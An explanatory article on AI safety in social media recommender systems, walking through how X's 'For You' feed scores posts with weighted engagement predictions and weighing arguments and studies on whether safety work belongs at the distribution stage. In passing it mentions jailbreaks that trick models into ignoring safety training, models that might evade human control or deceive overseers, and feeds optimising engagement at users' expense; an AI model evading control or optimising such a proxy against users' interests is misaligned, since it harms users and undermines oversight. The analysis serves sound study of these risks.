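# AI safety interventions in recommender systems and social media feeds

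## How a feed chooses what people see

A recommender system is an AI system that picks and orders items for each user, usually by predicting what that user will do. Recommender systems fill the main feeds of social networks such as Facebook, TikTok, LinkedIn and X. They also choose videos on streaming services, results in search engines and products in online shops. A platform usually runs several recommender systems. *Better Feeds* (Moehring, Cooper and colleagues, 2025), a guide by academic and industry specialists, notes that the main feed, sidebars, account suggestions and advertising slots may each have a separate system with its own objective.

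The field of AI safety tries to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. Many of its tools are model-level safeguards, which are protections within an AI model, such as training it to refuse certain requests. A recommender system acts later, at the distribution stage, when the content already exists and the platform decides who sees it, in what order and how often. How far safety work should extend into that stage, and what it could usefully do there, depends on how a feed chooses what to show.

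### One post's route to the screen

X offers an unusually detailed view of the process. In August 2026, the company published the code of its "For You" feed, along with the numerical settings it uses in production (Antipov, 2026, *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*). Suppose a teacher posts a short explanation of how heat pumps work, and an hour later a stranger who often reads about home heating opens the app.

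The system first fetches the stranger's recent activity and the list of accounts they follow. Then it gathers candidates, the posts that might go into this feed. According to the documentation X (2026) published with its code, one component supplies recent posts from followed accounts, and another searches the rest of the network. The stranger does not follow the teacher, so the heat pump post has to come through the search. One neural network turns the stranger's history into a list of numbers, and a second does the same for every post. The system multiplies the two lists together, entry by entry, and adds up the results. A high total indicates a promising match. This method is crude, but it has to use little computation because it runs over a huge pool of posts. It produces a few thousand candidates, according to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blogger's walkthrough of the August code.

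Simple filters then remove duplicates, old posts, posts the stranger has already seen, and posts from accounts they have blocked or containing words they have muted. For each remaining post, a larger model named Phoenix estimates the probability that the stranger will like it, reply to it, repost it, copy its link, report it and so on. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* counts about sixty such predictions per post. The system combines them into a single ranking score.

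Phoenix scores each candidate post independently of the others. X's engineers chose this so that a post's score does not depend on what else is in the batch, which lets them store scores and reuse them for three minutes. As a result, the score cannot reflect that nine similar posts are candidates for the same screen, so any limit on repetition has to be applied after scoring.

X applies several such corrections. A second post by the same author keeps 62.5% of its score, a third keeps 43.75%, and the multiplier never falls below 25%. Posts from accounts the viewer does not follow, such as the teacher's, keep 75%. The teacher's post may also get some help, because in the August settings X could lift one little-seen post by an author with fewer than 1,000 followers to around fifteenth or sixteenth place. X also spreads out similar posts.

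The system picks 50 posts and shows about 35. It picks extra because a separate set of visibility rules runs after the ranking and may drop a post or put it behind a warning. Posts from accounts a user follows skip 26 of these checks. If a spam classifier wrongly flags the heat pump post, the teacher's followers may still see it, but it disappears from everyone else's recommendations. Finally, X inserts advertisements and may move ordinary posts so that each advertisement appears next to suitable material.

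Other large platforms follow the same broad plan, though the order varies. Moehring and colleagues describe a typical sequence that starts with moderation, which removes rule-breaking items, and continues with candidate generation, ranking and re-ranking. X, by contrast, makes its last safety checks near the end.

### The ranking score

The core of the system is a weighted sum:

score = sum of (weight × predicted probability of each action)

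The model learns the probabilities from data. People at the company set the weights, which express how much the platform values each action. For example, a feed with only two actions might give a like a weight of 1 and a comment a weight of 15. These weights and the probabilities that follow are illustrative.

The heat pump explainer is pleasant to read and leaves little to argue about, so the model predicts a 0.10 chance that the viewer will like it and a 0.01 chance that they will comment. A second post insults people who own heat pumps. Fewer viewers would like it but more would reply, so the model predicts a 0.05 chance of a like and a 0.04 chance of a comment.

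- Explainer: (1 × 0.10) + (15 × 0.01) = 0.25
- Insult: (1 × 0.05) + (15 × 0.04) = 0.65

The insult ranks first because of the value the formula gives a comment. With these probabilities, it ranks first whenever a comment counts for more than about 1.7 likes. No one at the company wrote a rule in favour of insults, and the model's predictions may be perfectly accurate.

X's real weights in August 2026, as Antipov lists them, included these:

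| Predicted action | Weight |
|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 |
| Repost | 1 |
| Follow the author | 4 |
| Reply, quote, or send by direct message | 5 |
| Copy the link | 20 |
| Block the author | −31.2 |
| Tap "not interested" | −43.2 |
| Mute the author | −58.8 |
| Report the post | −234 |

Under these weights, with a comment counted as a reply, the insult still scores higher than the explainer, 0.225 to 0.10. The negative weights can reverse that. If the model also predicted a 0.3% chance of a "not interested" tap for the insult, and none for the explainer, the insult would lose its lead. However, a user who wants to argue might not tap that button.

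The weights in such a table multiply predictions about one viewer, not the number of likes or reports a post has collected. Social Media Today, a trade publication, misread them when it described replies as worth about 5 points "per action", as did people who claimed that one report cancels 468 likes (234 divided by 0.5). Antipov writes that X's developers added a note to the code to explain that the weights apply to predictions. A report is on average more than a thousand times less likely than a like, so it needs a large weight to have much effect on the score. If a viewer has a 0.05 chance of liking a post and a 0.00005 chance of reporting it, the like adds 0.025 to the score and the report subtracts about 0.012.

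Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, wrote in August 2026 that the reply predictor had been the largest contributor to people seeing "ragebait", posts meant to make readers angry. In the same post, reproduced in Engadget's *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats*, he said that X had given the predictor a "15x boost" for posts by friends. The boost in the published code is smaller. According to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, X adds 15 to the usual reply weight of 5 when the viewer and the author follow each other and the post is an original one, which makes the weight four times as large. Posts by strangers, including insults, don't get this boost.

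Platforms also adjust their weights often, as Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us* observed of an earlier release, and X has continued to do so. Mick's *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a user's reading of the December 2026 code, reports a weight of 0.708 for a like and −55.72 for "not interested". Mick also found that the public files lacked the switch that controls whether a new rule about reply-baiting posts takes effect. Published code is good evidence of how a feed works in general, but weaker evidence of what the servers were doing on a given day.

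Some platforms do not use fixed weights. In a design that Moehring and colleagues describe, the company assigns a value to each kind of past behaviour and trains a neural network to predict the total value of showing an item. The company's priorities are then reflected in the labels on the training data, where they would be harder for outsiders to find.

### Signals, and how behaviour becomes training data

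The platform bases the predictions on signals, the data it holds about users, items and circumstances. Engagement signals are behaviour that the platform takes as a sign of interest, such as watch time, clicks, likes and comments. Explicit signals are preferences that users state through surveys, topic choices, "not interested" buttons or written instructions.

Every scroll produces engagement signals, but they are often ambiguous. For example, people comment both on posts they enjoy and on posts they detest. Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) quotes the computer scientist Michael Bernstein as saying that platforms treat angry and approving engagement alike, as a wish for more. Moehring and colleagues add that some signals, such as resharing a link without opening it, record an impulse, while others, such as survey answers, record a considered choice. They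 expect feeds that rely on deliberate and clearly stated signals to match users' aspirations better, but they don't want platforms to discard engagement data, because some quick reactions may predict well what people value.

Only some explicit signals work as direct commands. On X, muting a word does, because a filter removes matching posts before scoring. Tapping "not interested" also feeds a prediction about which other posts the user would reject, and that prediction is one more term in the sum that scores each post.

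The stranger's reply to the insulting post joins their activity history, which the system can use the next time it gathers and scores posts. More slowly, the platform turns its logs into training examples. Each example pairs a post and a viewer with what the viewer did, and training adjusts the model until its predictions fit these examples. The logs can't include people's reactions to posts that the feed never showed them. A system that trains on its own past choices can therefore confirm them, which is one reason its long-run effects on users are hard to measure.

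### What language models do in a feed

Language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, are now used in several parts of this process. X's ranking model, Phoenix, is a transformer, the neural network design that most language models use. X's engineers adapted its code from Grok-1, a language model released by X's sister company xAI. A chatbot predicts the next word from the words before it, while Phoenix predicts how a viewer will respond to a candidate post from the sequence of that viewer's past actions. X says that it has removed "every single hand-engineered feature" from the system, along with most rules of thumb. As a result, much of what determines a post's rank lies in learned parameters that nobody can interpret simply by reading them, even with access to the code.

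Language models also label content. X's May 2026 release included a service named Grox, which detects spam, sorts posts into categories and helps enforce the platform's policies. Mick reports that by December a check based on Grok was marking posts that fish for replies, and that another label, "llm slop", was for low-grade machine-written replies.

LinkedIn uses a language model to find candidate posts for a member's feed. *Large Scale Retrieval for the LinkedIn Feed using Causal Language Models* (2025) describes how the company further trained a large language model on engagement signals for this task. LinkedIn also tried language models for ranking, but chose a transformer that works on sequences of member activity. In *An Industrial-Scale Sequential Recommender for LinkedIn Feed Ranking*, Hertel, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) report that this transformer gave the best mix of results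 and running costs. By the time of the paper, it had served most of the feed's traffic for over three months, on a network of 1.2 billion members. Compared with the previous model, it raised time spent by 2.10%, and likes, comments and reshares by 3.52%.

Those are engagement measures. A model that understands text could in principle tell an explanation from an insult, but if a company trains it to predict engagement and judges it by engagement, the model will use that understanding to find whatever people will react to.

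### From training a model to distributing its output

If a chatbot wrote the insulting post, there are four steps between the chatbot's training and a stranger reading the insult, and different parties usually carry them out.

| Step | Who controls it | What a safety measure can act on |
|---|---|---|
| Training: a developer builds the model from data and feedback | The AI developer | Training data, learned refusals, tests before release |
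| Deployment: a company offers the model through an app or a programming interface | The developer, or a firm that builds on its model | Filters on requests and answers, usage limits, bans on abusive customers, marks that record a file's origin |
| Publication: someone posts the output | The account holder, under the platform's rules | Checks on accounts, scans of uploads, labels, removal |
| Distribution: the feed selects an audience | The platform, within the law and the user's settings | Choice of candidates, weights, filters, limits on repetition, user controls |

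Once an AI developer lets anyone download a model, it can no longer filter what the downloaded copies produce. Even when a chatbot is well guarded, people can copy its text to a site the developer does not control. A platform can slow the spread of a post without knowing which model wrote it, or whether a model wrote it at all. However, it cannot prevent the text from being written or reach copies that spread by private message or on other sites.

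Chatbots and platforms also have different information. A chatbot asked to write one rude sentence about heat pumps has no information about whether four people or four million will read it. The platform has the audience figures, but it may have no record of the request or of the hundred variants the same person asked for in the same minute.

A recommender system is both the channel through which other systems' output reaches people and an AI system itself, which a company trains and deploys to order posts. Safety work can treat it as a place to limit harm from other models or as a model whose own objective needs correcting. In the heat pump example, a filter that caught machine-written insults would remove one post, but the comment weight of 15 would still raise the ranking of the next insult, whoever wrote it.

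## Deciding whether a risk belongs at the distribution stage

People who work on AI safety disagree about how much of it should happen outside the companies that train models. McDermid, Jia and Habli distinguish two kinds of work in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (2025). "Upstream" safety means assessing a general-purpose model apart from any particular application, for example to find out whether it could evade human control or explain how to make a bomb. "Downstream" safety is the traditional engineering practice of assessing a system where people use it, such as a self-driving car on certain roads in certain weather. A social media feed is downstream of the chatbots and image generators whose output appears in it.

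There are two arguments for extending safety work to the feed. One is about people who misuse AI models, and the other is about the recommender system's own objective. They support different interventions and face different objections.

### Misuse that breaks no safeguard

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the argument from misuse in *AI safety is not a model property*, published in AI Snake Oil in March 2024. They are concerned with harmful uses that don't require a jailbreak, which is a prompt that tricks a model into ignoring its safety training. Much of the worry about misuse concerns jailbreaks, but Narayanan and Kapoor think developers might eventually fix those.

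Phishing emails, for example, trick people into opening harmful links or attachments. Such an email may only mention an urgent deadline and ask the recipient to open a file, as many honest emails do. The harmful part is in the file, which the model that wrote the email never receives. To make the model refuse to write phishing emails, a developer would therefore have to make it refuse to write emails at all. A mail scanner is better placed to stop phishing because it can inspect the attachment and check the link against a list of known malicious sites.

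Disinformation raises the same problem. Even if a developer trained a model that never produced a false statement, a propagandist could ask it for accurate summaries of news stories and add the misleading context afterwards. Narayanan and Kapoor cite research which found that true but misleading information on social media did 50 times as much to increase vaccine hesitancy as false information did.

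They conclude that defences against misuse should be mainly outside the model, at the places where attackers use its output. They still want developers to test and train their models, and they list some outputs that a model should refuse whatever the user's purpose, such as child sexual abuse material. They also say the argument applies less strongly to problems other than misuse, such as bias and accidents.

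However, a defence outside the model belongs in the feed only when the harmful output passes through the recommender system. The phishing defence belongs with the email provider. For biological weapons, the hard steps that Narayanan and Kapoor list are obtaining materials, growing the organism and releasing it, so the outside defences would involve suppliers and laboratories.

Placing defences at the distribution stage also shifts their cost from the AI developer to the platform. If a chatbot makes spam cheaper to write, the platform pays for the extra filtering while the chatbot's developer keeps the subscription fees. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that downstream defences are expensive for the rest of society. They think developers should bear some of that cost but know of no legal tool that would make them pay.

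In *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* (2024), Cullen O'Keefe agreed with many of the arguments that safety is not a model property, but rejected the general claim. O'Keefe thinks some measures make sense within the model and others belong in the surrounding system or the place of use, and that a blanket statement excluding either is unhelpful.

The two sides are closer than their titles suggest, since Narayanan and Kapoor themselves make exceptions. They still disagree about where to look first. O'Keefe's position is safer, but anyone who accepts it still has to decide where to address each risk.

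*Why AI safety should live wherever AI is deployed* (2026), a post by a cybersecurity practitioner, extends the case for downstream work. It describes a "factory-gate fallacy", the belief that safety work ends where the product is made. Airlines run their own safety departments even though Boeing and Airbus build the planes. Since 2011, US banking regulators have expected banks to manage the risk of any quantitative model they use, including those bought from vendors. For AI systems that affect more than a million people a week, the post proposes a named risk owner, an independent validator and an internal audit. The main feeds of the large social networks easily exceed that threshold.

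The comparison with aviation has limits. Regulators certify aircraft as well as supervising airlines, so the example supports safety work on both building and operating a system. An airline also suffers when its planes crash, while a platform may lose nothing when its feed harms people. The post acknowledges in general terms that those who would bear the harm are often not those who choose to deploy the system. A platform such as X also trains its own ranking model, so it corresponds to both the manufacturer and the airline.

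### The recommender system's own objective

The argument about objectives is older and was made in 2019 by Ivan Vendrov and Jeremy Nixon in *Aligning Recommender Systems as Cause Area*. They proposed recommender systems as a field of work for effective altruists, people who try to find the most useful ways to do good. They observed that platforms optimise feeds for clicks, time spent and daily users because these are easy to measure, even though these measures correlate only weakly with what users care about. In the heat pump example, the insult ranked first for this kind of reason, without any misuse.

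Vendrov and Nixon define an aligned recommender as one that gives more weight to what users would want if they had more information and more time to think. It should also take less effort to supervise and carry less risk of severe unwanted effects, such as showing someone traumatising material.

They gave two reasons for working on this. The direct one is the scale of use. They estimated that people spent 2.4 billion hours a day with recommender systems, or 100 million years of human time every year. If better recommendations improved that time by 1%, the gain would equal a million years of healthy life annually. The 1% is a guess, and the estimated gain rises or falls in proportion to it.

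The other reason is that the work might help with AGI, meaning AI with general abilities at or above the human level. Vendrov and Nixon argued that the two fields share several technical problems:

- Resisting manipulation. Intelligence agencies and marketers attack feeds constantly, with more resources than any company's internal test team.
- Learning from human feedback. Feeds have huge numbers of users, whose goals (getting fit, seeing more of their friends) are more complicated than those in a laboratory task.
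- Communicating with people. A safe system may need to explain its choices and ask users what they really want.

Because feeds are already in use, researchers could try a solution and learn quickly whether it worked. Vendrov and Nixon guessed that aligning recommenders would solve between 1% and 10% of the AGI alignment problem. They combined this with an estimate from the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that doubling all work on that problem would cut AI risk by about 1%, which gave a reduction in AI risk of 0.01% to 0.1%. Vendrov added a note expressing "very low confidence that these numbers mean anything".

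The case for spillover has weakened since then, though this doesn't affect the direct reason. Chatbots now give developers a large supply of human feedback, so they have less need to look for it in feeds. Methods have also moved the other way, from language models to feeds. For example, X adapted a language model's code to rank posts, and LinkedIn trained a language model to find posts.

### Whether the lessons carry over

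Rohin Shah, an AI alignment researcher, doubted from the start that many lessons from recommender systems would carry over to alignment. In Shah's view, alignment is hard mainly because an AI system acts deliberately and makes plans in situations it has not met before, which recommender systems do not do. Shah therefore advised people who care about alignment to work on it directly.

In the comments on the essay, Vendrov replied that some recommenders do come close. A small but growing share used reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding the results of its actions. Vendrov argued that such systems can carry out new and complex sequences of actions towards an objective, and that they constantly encounter new situations because the world around them changes. Shah answered that most systems trained this way are better described as repeating what worked before, with the possible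 exception of the very largest projects, such as AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for board games.

X's published code supports Shah's view on this point, at least for ranking, because the system scores each post separately and so does not plan a series of posts to change the viewer.

But a system can cause trouble without planning. Safety researchers also study systems that optimise a poor stand-in for what people want, and the comment weight in the heat pump example is a simple case. By working on feeds, they could learn something about choosing an objective and noticing when it goes wrong, though much less about an AI that tries to deceive its overseers.

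### Changes made without a clear harm

Shah also thought the evidence of harm was poor. Vendrov came to agree, and in October 2021 the authors added a note to their essay, calling the evidence for concrete harms "quite weak and speculative". Researchers have since run large experiments on live feeds, so the note does not describe the current evidence.

The objection does not depend only on the state of the evidence, though. If no one can say what is wrong with a feed, Shah argued, no one can be confident that a change will help. In the exchange with Vendrov, Shah imagined several well-meant changes that backfire:

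- A platform collects a few thousand considered judgements about posts and trains its feed to match them. The examples are too few, and the system gives high scores to terrible posts of a kind that nobody rated.
- The people who supplied the judgements are unlike the other users, and those who wanted mindless fun can no longer find it.
- Users can tell the feed in plain language what they want, and they ask it for evidence that their political opponents are awful.

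Vendrov and Nixon had raised similar worries themselves. A feed that suppresses anger would also suppress justified anger, such as the reaction to the poor preparation for Hurricane Katrina, and a company able to reduce anger could also use that ability to increase it. They also feared that a pleasant and trustworthy feed might persuade the public that AI in general was safe.

Vendrov answered that a few changes would be good in most plausible circumstances, even if feeds have no particular problem. The examples were optimising for people's considered judgement, letting users give instructions in ordinary language, and opening the systems to researchers. Shah was not persuaded and asked why altruists should expect to do better than the company's own staff. They might have an advantage where the company's incentives lead it away from what is good, but someone would first have to identify such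 a case.

An engineer who worked on Netflix's recommender made a more practical complaint in the same thread. The engineer did not know how to measure whether a recommender was aligned, and so could not tell whether the company was making progress.

Together, these points are a good reason to distrust broad plans to make feeds better for people. They are a much weaker objection to a specific aim, such as reducing how often users under 18 see ten videos about self-harm in a row. Such a change might still backfire, but the platform could check by counting those runs of videos, asking the users how they were doing, and comparing them with a control group.

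### Competition with catastrophic risks

*Why AI safety should live wherever AI is deployed* argues that short timelines strengthen the case for spreading safety researchers out. Under time pressure, organisations hand control to AI systems faster than they learn to govern them, and this happens where the systems are in use. The paper is responding to the concern that spending the year on video recommendations can seem irresponsible for a safety researcher if AI may soon help someone kill thousands of people.

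The post also argues that the shortage is of funded jobs, not people. MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, accepts about 4–7% of applicants. An earlier version, *Why AI safety has to live wherever AI is deployed*, describes the rejected applicants as capable, but the acceptance rate shows only that many people want to enter the field, not how many of them could do the work.

Both versions concede that the argument fails for some risks. Where AI could help with biological or chemical weapons, or with attacks that disable infrastructure, the AI developer has to take the decisive measures, because no one downstream could repair the damage. Both versions also accept that a few specialists, such as those who study the inner workings of models, can achieve more at a leading laboratory.

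The spillover argument also depends on timing. Vendrov and Nixon's median estimate was that 10 to 30 people working for three to five years could bring forward the wide adoption of aligned recommenders by three years. If AGI arrives within a few years, lessons from that programme would probably come too late to influence it, though less harmful feeds would still benefit users in the meantime.

Shah thinks the skills needed to fix feeds and to prevent catastrophes overlap so much that personal fit will not usually settle which problem someone should work on. That seems right for machine-learning researchers. It is less convincing for survey designers, product managers and the engineers who already run ranking systems, because few of them would otherwise work on safeguards against threats such as nerve agents.

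### Platform regulation under another name

Governments already regulate platforms, and platforms have fought spam and abuse for years, so calling this AI safety might only add a new label. One commenter on Vendrov and Nixon's essay wrote that aligning recommenders is "not a research problem" but one of coordination and politics, since the algorithms already maximise engagement, as their creators intended. Another thought the issue had received a huge amount of attention and that everyone working in the area was probably well aware of it.

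Vendrov and Nixon estimated that thousands of people worked on recommender systems, but that probably fewer than 100 worked full-time on aligning them with users' values. In the comments, Vendrov argued that a lack of research was holding back progress more than a lack of incentives. Twitter had publicly asked researchers for ways to measure the health of its conversations, and Facebook had chosen to demote news. Vendrov believed that most companies would optimise for a well-tested measure of value to users if someone gave them one, even if doing so somewhat reduced short-term growth.

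The feeds described so far show little sign of that. X still ranks posts by predicted reactions, and LinkedIn judged its new ranking model by engagement. Perhaps no one has offered these companies a good enough measure. But the commenter who blamed politics has a strong point, because researchers cannot make a company adopt a measure it does not want.

Laws can require platforms to address these risks. For example, the Digital Services Act (DSA) requires very large platforms in the EU to assess and reduce the risks of their services, including their recommender systems. But according to the 2026 posts, regulators can't supervise a system as it runs, even though they can demand a safe result, so the platform still needs staff who know how to make the system safe. AI safety researchers can help because they have experience looking for flaws in a system's objective, attacking a system before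 release to find its weaknesses, and tracing how a model's output leads to harm later. Platform engineers already know some of this, and many of the resulting measures will look like ordinary moderation.

Contrary to the complaint about labels, examining a feed in operation follows an old idea of safety. McDermid and colleagues point out that traditional safety engineering assesses a system in its context of use. But the choice of label does not settle who has the authority to decide which lawful posts a platform should demote.

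### Three questions for placing a risk

Since neither argument covers every risk, each risk needs its own decision. Three questions do most of the work.

A feed has a large influence on harm that grows with every viewer or repetition. But if one reader with bad intentions is enough to cause the harm, cutting a post's reach from a million people to a thousand leaves most of the danger in place.

One consideration is whether the model that produces the content can tell harmful from legitimate use based on the request. Even if it can't, a developer can sensibly refuse a whole category of requests if few people have a good reason to make them, or if a single mistake could be disastrous.

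A risk may belong at the distribution stage if judging it requires information that the platform has and the model lacks. This may include how many people saw a post, which accounts act together, who has complained, and what a user watched before.

A harm that needs no audience calls for safeguards in the model or limits on who may use it. If the harm needs an audience, and the platform can recognise it but the model cannot, the main measures belong at the distribution stage. When the model and the platform can both act on useful information, both should do so. If neither can, the defence has to come from elsewhere, such as the police, a school or a chemical supplier.

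| Case | Needs an audience? | Can the model tell? | Does the platform see more? | Main measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapon instructions | No, one reader is enough | Sometimes | Rarely, because the chat is private | Model-level safeguards and access limits |
| Mass-produced political posts | Yes | No | Yes: accounts, timing, reach | Distribution |
| Sexual deepfake of a real person | Partly | Not whether the person consented, but it can refuse all such images | Yes: complaints and copies | Both |
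| Teenager's feed of lawful sad videos | Yes, the same viewer again and again | No, and often no generative model is involved | Yes: the whole sequence | Distribution |

If someone asks a chatbot how to make a nerve agent and reads the answer in private, no change to a social media feed can help, because the answer never passes through one. If the person later posts the instructions, the platform should remove them, but at least one dangerous person will already have them.

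The model will not always recognise the danger, because someone can split the task into ordinary laboratory questions. In 2024 Narayanan and Kapoor used this to argue against relying on the model. They wrote that the information was already on the internet, and that a model would have to refuse all help with bioengineering to guarantee that it never helped a bioterrorist. Their first point is weaker now, because *Why AI safety should live wherever AI is deployed* reports that models can materially help with biological and chemical weapons. The stakes are high enough that a developer can accept many mistaken refusals, or open sensitive subjects only to approved users.

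Leading developers already work along these lines. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, compares the policies of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and others in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. The shared elements include thresholds at which a capability would require new protections, limits on access, safeguards in the model, and security against theft of the model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work. A thief who had the weights could run the model without the company's filters. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has documented the known limitations of its members' protections. Those limitations are a reason to improve the safeguards or restrict access further, since changing a feed would not make up for them.

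Mass-produced political posts are easier to address at the distribution stage than in the chatbot that writes them. A campaign volunteer and someone who runs 500 fake accounts might each ask a chatbot for ten versions of a post about bus fares. The requests and posts are identical, so the chatbot can't distinguish the two people, and refusing both would block ordinary campaigning. But the platform can see that the 500 accounts opened in the same week and post within the same minute.

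The model's developer can still help. Narayanan and Kapoor note that it is easier to judge an account after hundreds of requests than each request as it arrives, and that a campaign discovered on social media can serve as evidence of intent. A platform that finds such a campaign could therefore send the posts to the developer, which could search its records for the customer who produced them. This fails if the campaign's operator runs a downloaded model, because the developer has no records.

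The platform can also mistake real people for fake accounts. Five hundred members of a trade union might paste the same message on the same evening because the union asked them to. Evidence that the accounts are fake is a better reason to act than evidence that the posts are alike or that a chatbot wrote them.

**Sexual deepfakes of a real person.** Narayanan and Kapoor first listed non-consensual sexual images among the outputs that a model can identify as harmful. They changed the text after a reader, belladoreai, pointed out that a model cannot determine whether the person pictured has consented. It can only refuse all intimate images. Narayanan and Kapoor think many developers are right to do that, because the loss to legitimate users is far smaller than if a model refused to write any emails.

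People can avoid such refusals by running an open model, which anyone can download. In an earlier collaboration, Narayanan, Kapoor and others found that, for these images, open models add substantially to the risk from tools that people already had. The platform is one of the few places left to act on images made with open models. It may also have information that the image generator lacked, because the person pictured can report the image. The platform can then remove it and look for copies.

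Making the picture can already wrong the person in it, though an audience makes the harm much worse. The picture may also spread through a school in private messages without ever appearing in a feed. Refusals by the image generator are therefore worthwhile even if a platform removes every reported copy.

A 15-year-old whose grandmother has died watches several videos about grief to the end. The recommender system treats the watch time as a sign of interest and recommends more, and within a few days most of the feed is about death and loneliness. The videos are lawful, and most of the people who made them had good reasons to. If an AI tool made some of them, there was no reason for it to refuse, because asking for a sad video is an ordinary request.

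Narayanan and Kapoor's argument does not apply here, because no one is misusing anything. Vendrov and Nixon's does, because the system is optimized for watch time, which may harm the viewer. Any harm comes from the number of videos and their order, and only the platform has a record of both. But the ranking system does not necessarily use that record well. A model that scores each video separately, as X's does with posts, may score the twentieth sad video highly for the same reasons as the first.

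Shah's warning applies here too. Some grieving teenagers may find comfort in these videos, and removing every video could leave those teenagers feeling more alone. Before changing anything, the platform needs to find out which part of the system is producing the run of videos and how the teenagers who watch them are doing.

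## Finding out what the ranking system gets wrong

The grieving 15-year-old's feed could be going wrong for either of two reasons. Watch time may be a poor measure of what the teenager values, so the system keeps showing videos the teenager would rather see less often. Or the system may plan several recommendations ahead and increase watch time by changing what the teenager wants, because someone with a strong taste for one subject is easier to keep watching.

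A platform can replace a poor measure with a better one, such as a survey. But a survey may not reveal that the system has changed users' tastes, because those users can sincerely report that they like what they see.

### Engagement and what people value

Economists distinguish revealed preferences, which they infer from what people do, from stated preferences, which people report. A feed that ranks posts by predicted engagement relies on revealed preferences, so it assumes that people's behavior shows what they want. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, call this assumption mistaken. They think the mistake may explain why many people regret the time they spend on platforms. If so, even a company that wanted its users to be happy could build a feed they regret.

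Better predictions would not solve this. In *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms*, Lerman (2026) argues that quick emotional reactions are more frequent than considered judgements and vary less between people. This makes them easier to predict, so a system that rewards accurate prediction of behaviour will favour them.

*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) measured the gap on Twitter, now X. In February 2023 the researchers recruited 806 American users, who installed a browser extension. It collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking algorithm had chosen for each person, hiding them while it did so. The researchers also fetched the ten newest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then answered questions about every tweet, with the two sets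 mixed in random order.

The newest-first feed served as the comparison, since a feed may be angry simply because the user chose to follow angry people. The table expresses each difference in standard deviations, a unit based on how much the answers varied within the newest-first feed.

| Outcome | Ranked feed compared with newest-first feed |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author, all tweets | +0.47 |
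| Anger expressed by the author, political tweets | +0.75 |
| Anger felt by the reader, all tweets | +0.27 |
| Author's hostility to the other political side | +0.24 |
| Reader's view of the other side after reading | −0.17 |
| Reader wants to see tweets like this, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Reader wants to see tweets like this, political tweets | −0.18 |

People slightly preferred the ranked tweets overall, so engagement was of some use as a guide. But it failed on politics, where the algorithm chose angrier tweets that people wanted less. Twitter's internal experiments had found that people spent more time on the platform with the ranked feed, so the company would not have found the problem using its usual measure.

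Readers of the ranked feed reported more of all four emotions in the survey: happiness, anger, sadness and anxiety. Milli and colleagues had expected the feed to make readers happier and less angry, because a company that tests whether users come back should favour pleasant posts.

The researchers also used GPT-4, a language model, to judge the tweets' content, and the results were similar. However, the participants were younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in a national survey. The audit was a single snapshot, so it can't show whether anyone's opinion of the other side changed for long. The algorithm also influenced the newest-first feed, since people often follow accounts that it has shown them.

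*Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) compared feeds with people's broader values. The researchers studied 715 American users of X in September and October 2024, using a standard list of 19 values that includes caring, tradition and societal security. A language model labelled the values expressed in posts, and the researchers calculated how closely the values in each user's feed matched that user's own ranking, on a scale from −1 (reverse order) to 1 (same order).

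Posts from followed accounts scored 0.30, so people had generally chosen accounts that shared their values. The algorithm's ranking of those posts scored −0.15. The mismatch was larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), and in a repeat of the study the Republican figure was slightly positive.

Replies may explain part of this. The posts that people liked or reposted matched their values fairly well, with scores between 0.22 and 0.41, but the scores for replies were close to zero (−0.07 for Democrats and 0.06 for Republicans). Yet Twitter's 2023 code gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like, and X's August 2026 settings still gave it ten times the weight. Epstein and colleagues suggest that people argue with posts they dislike, and that the system learns from those replies and shows them more such posts.

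The evidence for that loop is thin. It comes from 961 engagement events by 149 participants, and only 6.8% of engagement events were replies. The researchers say the mechanism still needs a causal test. A platform could run one by lowering the reply weight for some users and checking whether the mismatch shrinks.

### Why people's answers can mislead too

*Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia, 2026) studied 20 Americans aged 18 to 24. Each had one minute to scroll through eight real Facebook posts in a mock feed and react as they normally would. Participants then divided ten coins among eight other posts of the same kinds, according to how much they wanted such posts in an ideal feed. They gave significantly more coins to high-quality sources than to low-quality ones, but had not engaged with high-quality sources any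 more in the mock feed.

Participants also arranged a feed for an imaginary young person from 15 posts. Their choices resembled a ranking by total engagement even less than random orderings did. These results can't show how common the gap is, because Kim and colleagues excluded people who didn't have one. The engagement ranking was also cruder than a real feed's, since it was the same for everyone.

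Milli and colleagues tried something similar with their Twitter data, building each person a feed from the ten tweets they most wanted to see out of the roughly 20 they had rated. This feed contained less anger and political hostility than Twitter's. But almost all of the fall in hostility came from a drop in attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common, and the feed contained fewer tweets from political opponents.

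The young adults in the study by Kim and colleagues, by contrast, built feeds with about as much political variety as the engagement ranking produced. This may be because the two studies asked different questions. Milli and colleagues asked people what they wanted to see themselves, while Kim and colleagues asked participants to design a good feed for someone else. Someone might believe that young voters should hear from both parties and still not want posts from the opposing party in their own feed. A platform that plans to rank by survey answers therefore has to decide which question to ask.

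A small change to the ranking can also matter. When Milli and colleagues broke ties between equally wanted tweets in favour of the less hostile ones, readers saw much less hostility to the other side and no more tweets from their own.

People answering surveys may also give the answer they think the researcher wants, or get tired after rating many posts. Platforms collect far fewer survey responses than clicks, so they have to predict most of the answers users would have given.

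*The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) uses a mathematical model to work out how hard it would be for people who dislike their feed to train it by engaging differently. In the model, a person decides deliberately whether to start on an item, but impulse determines how long they continue.

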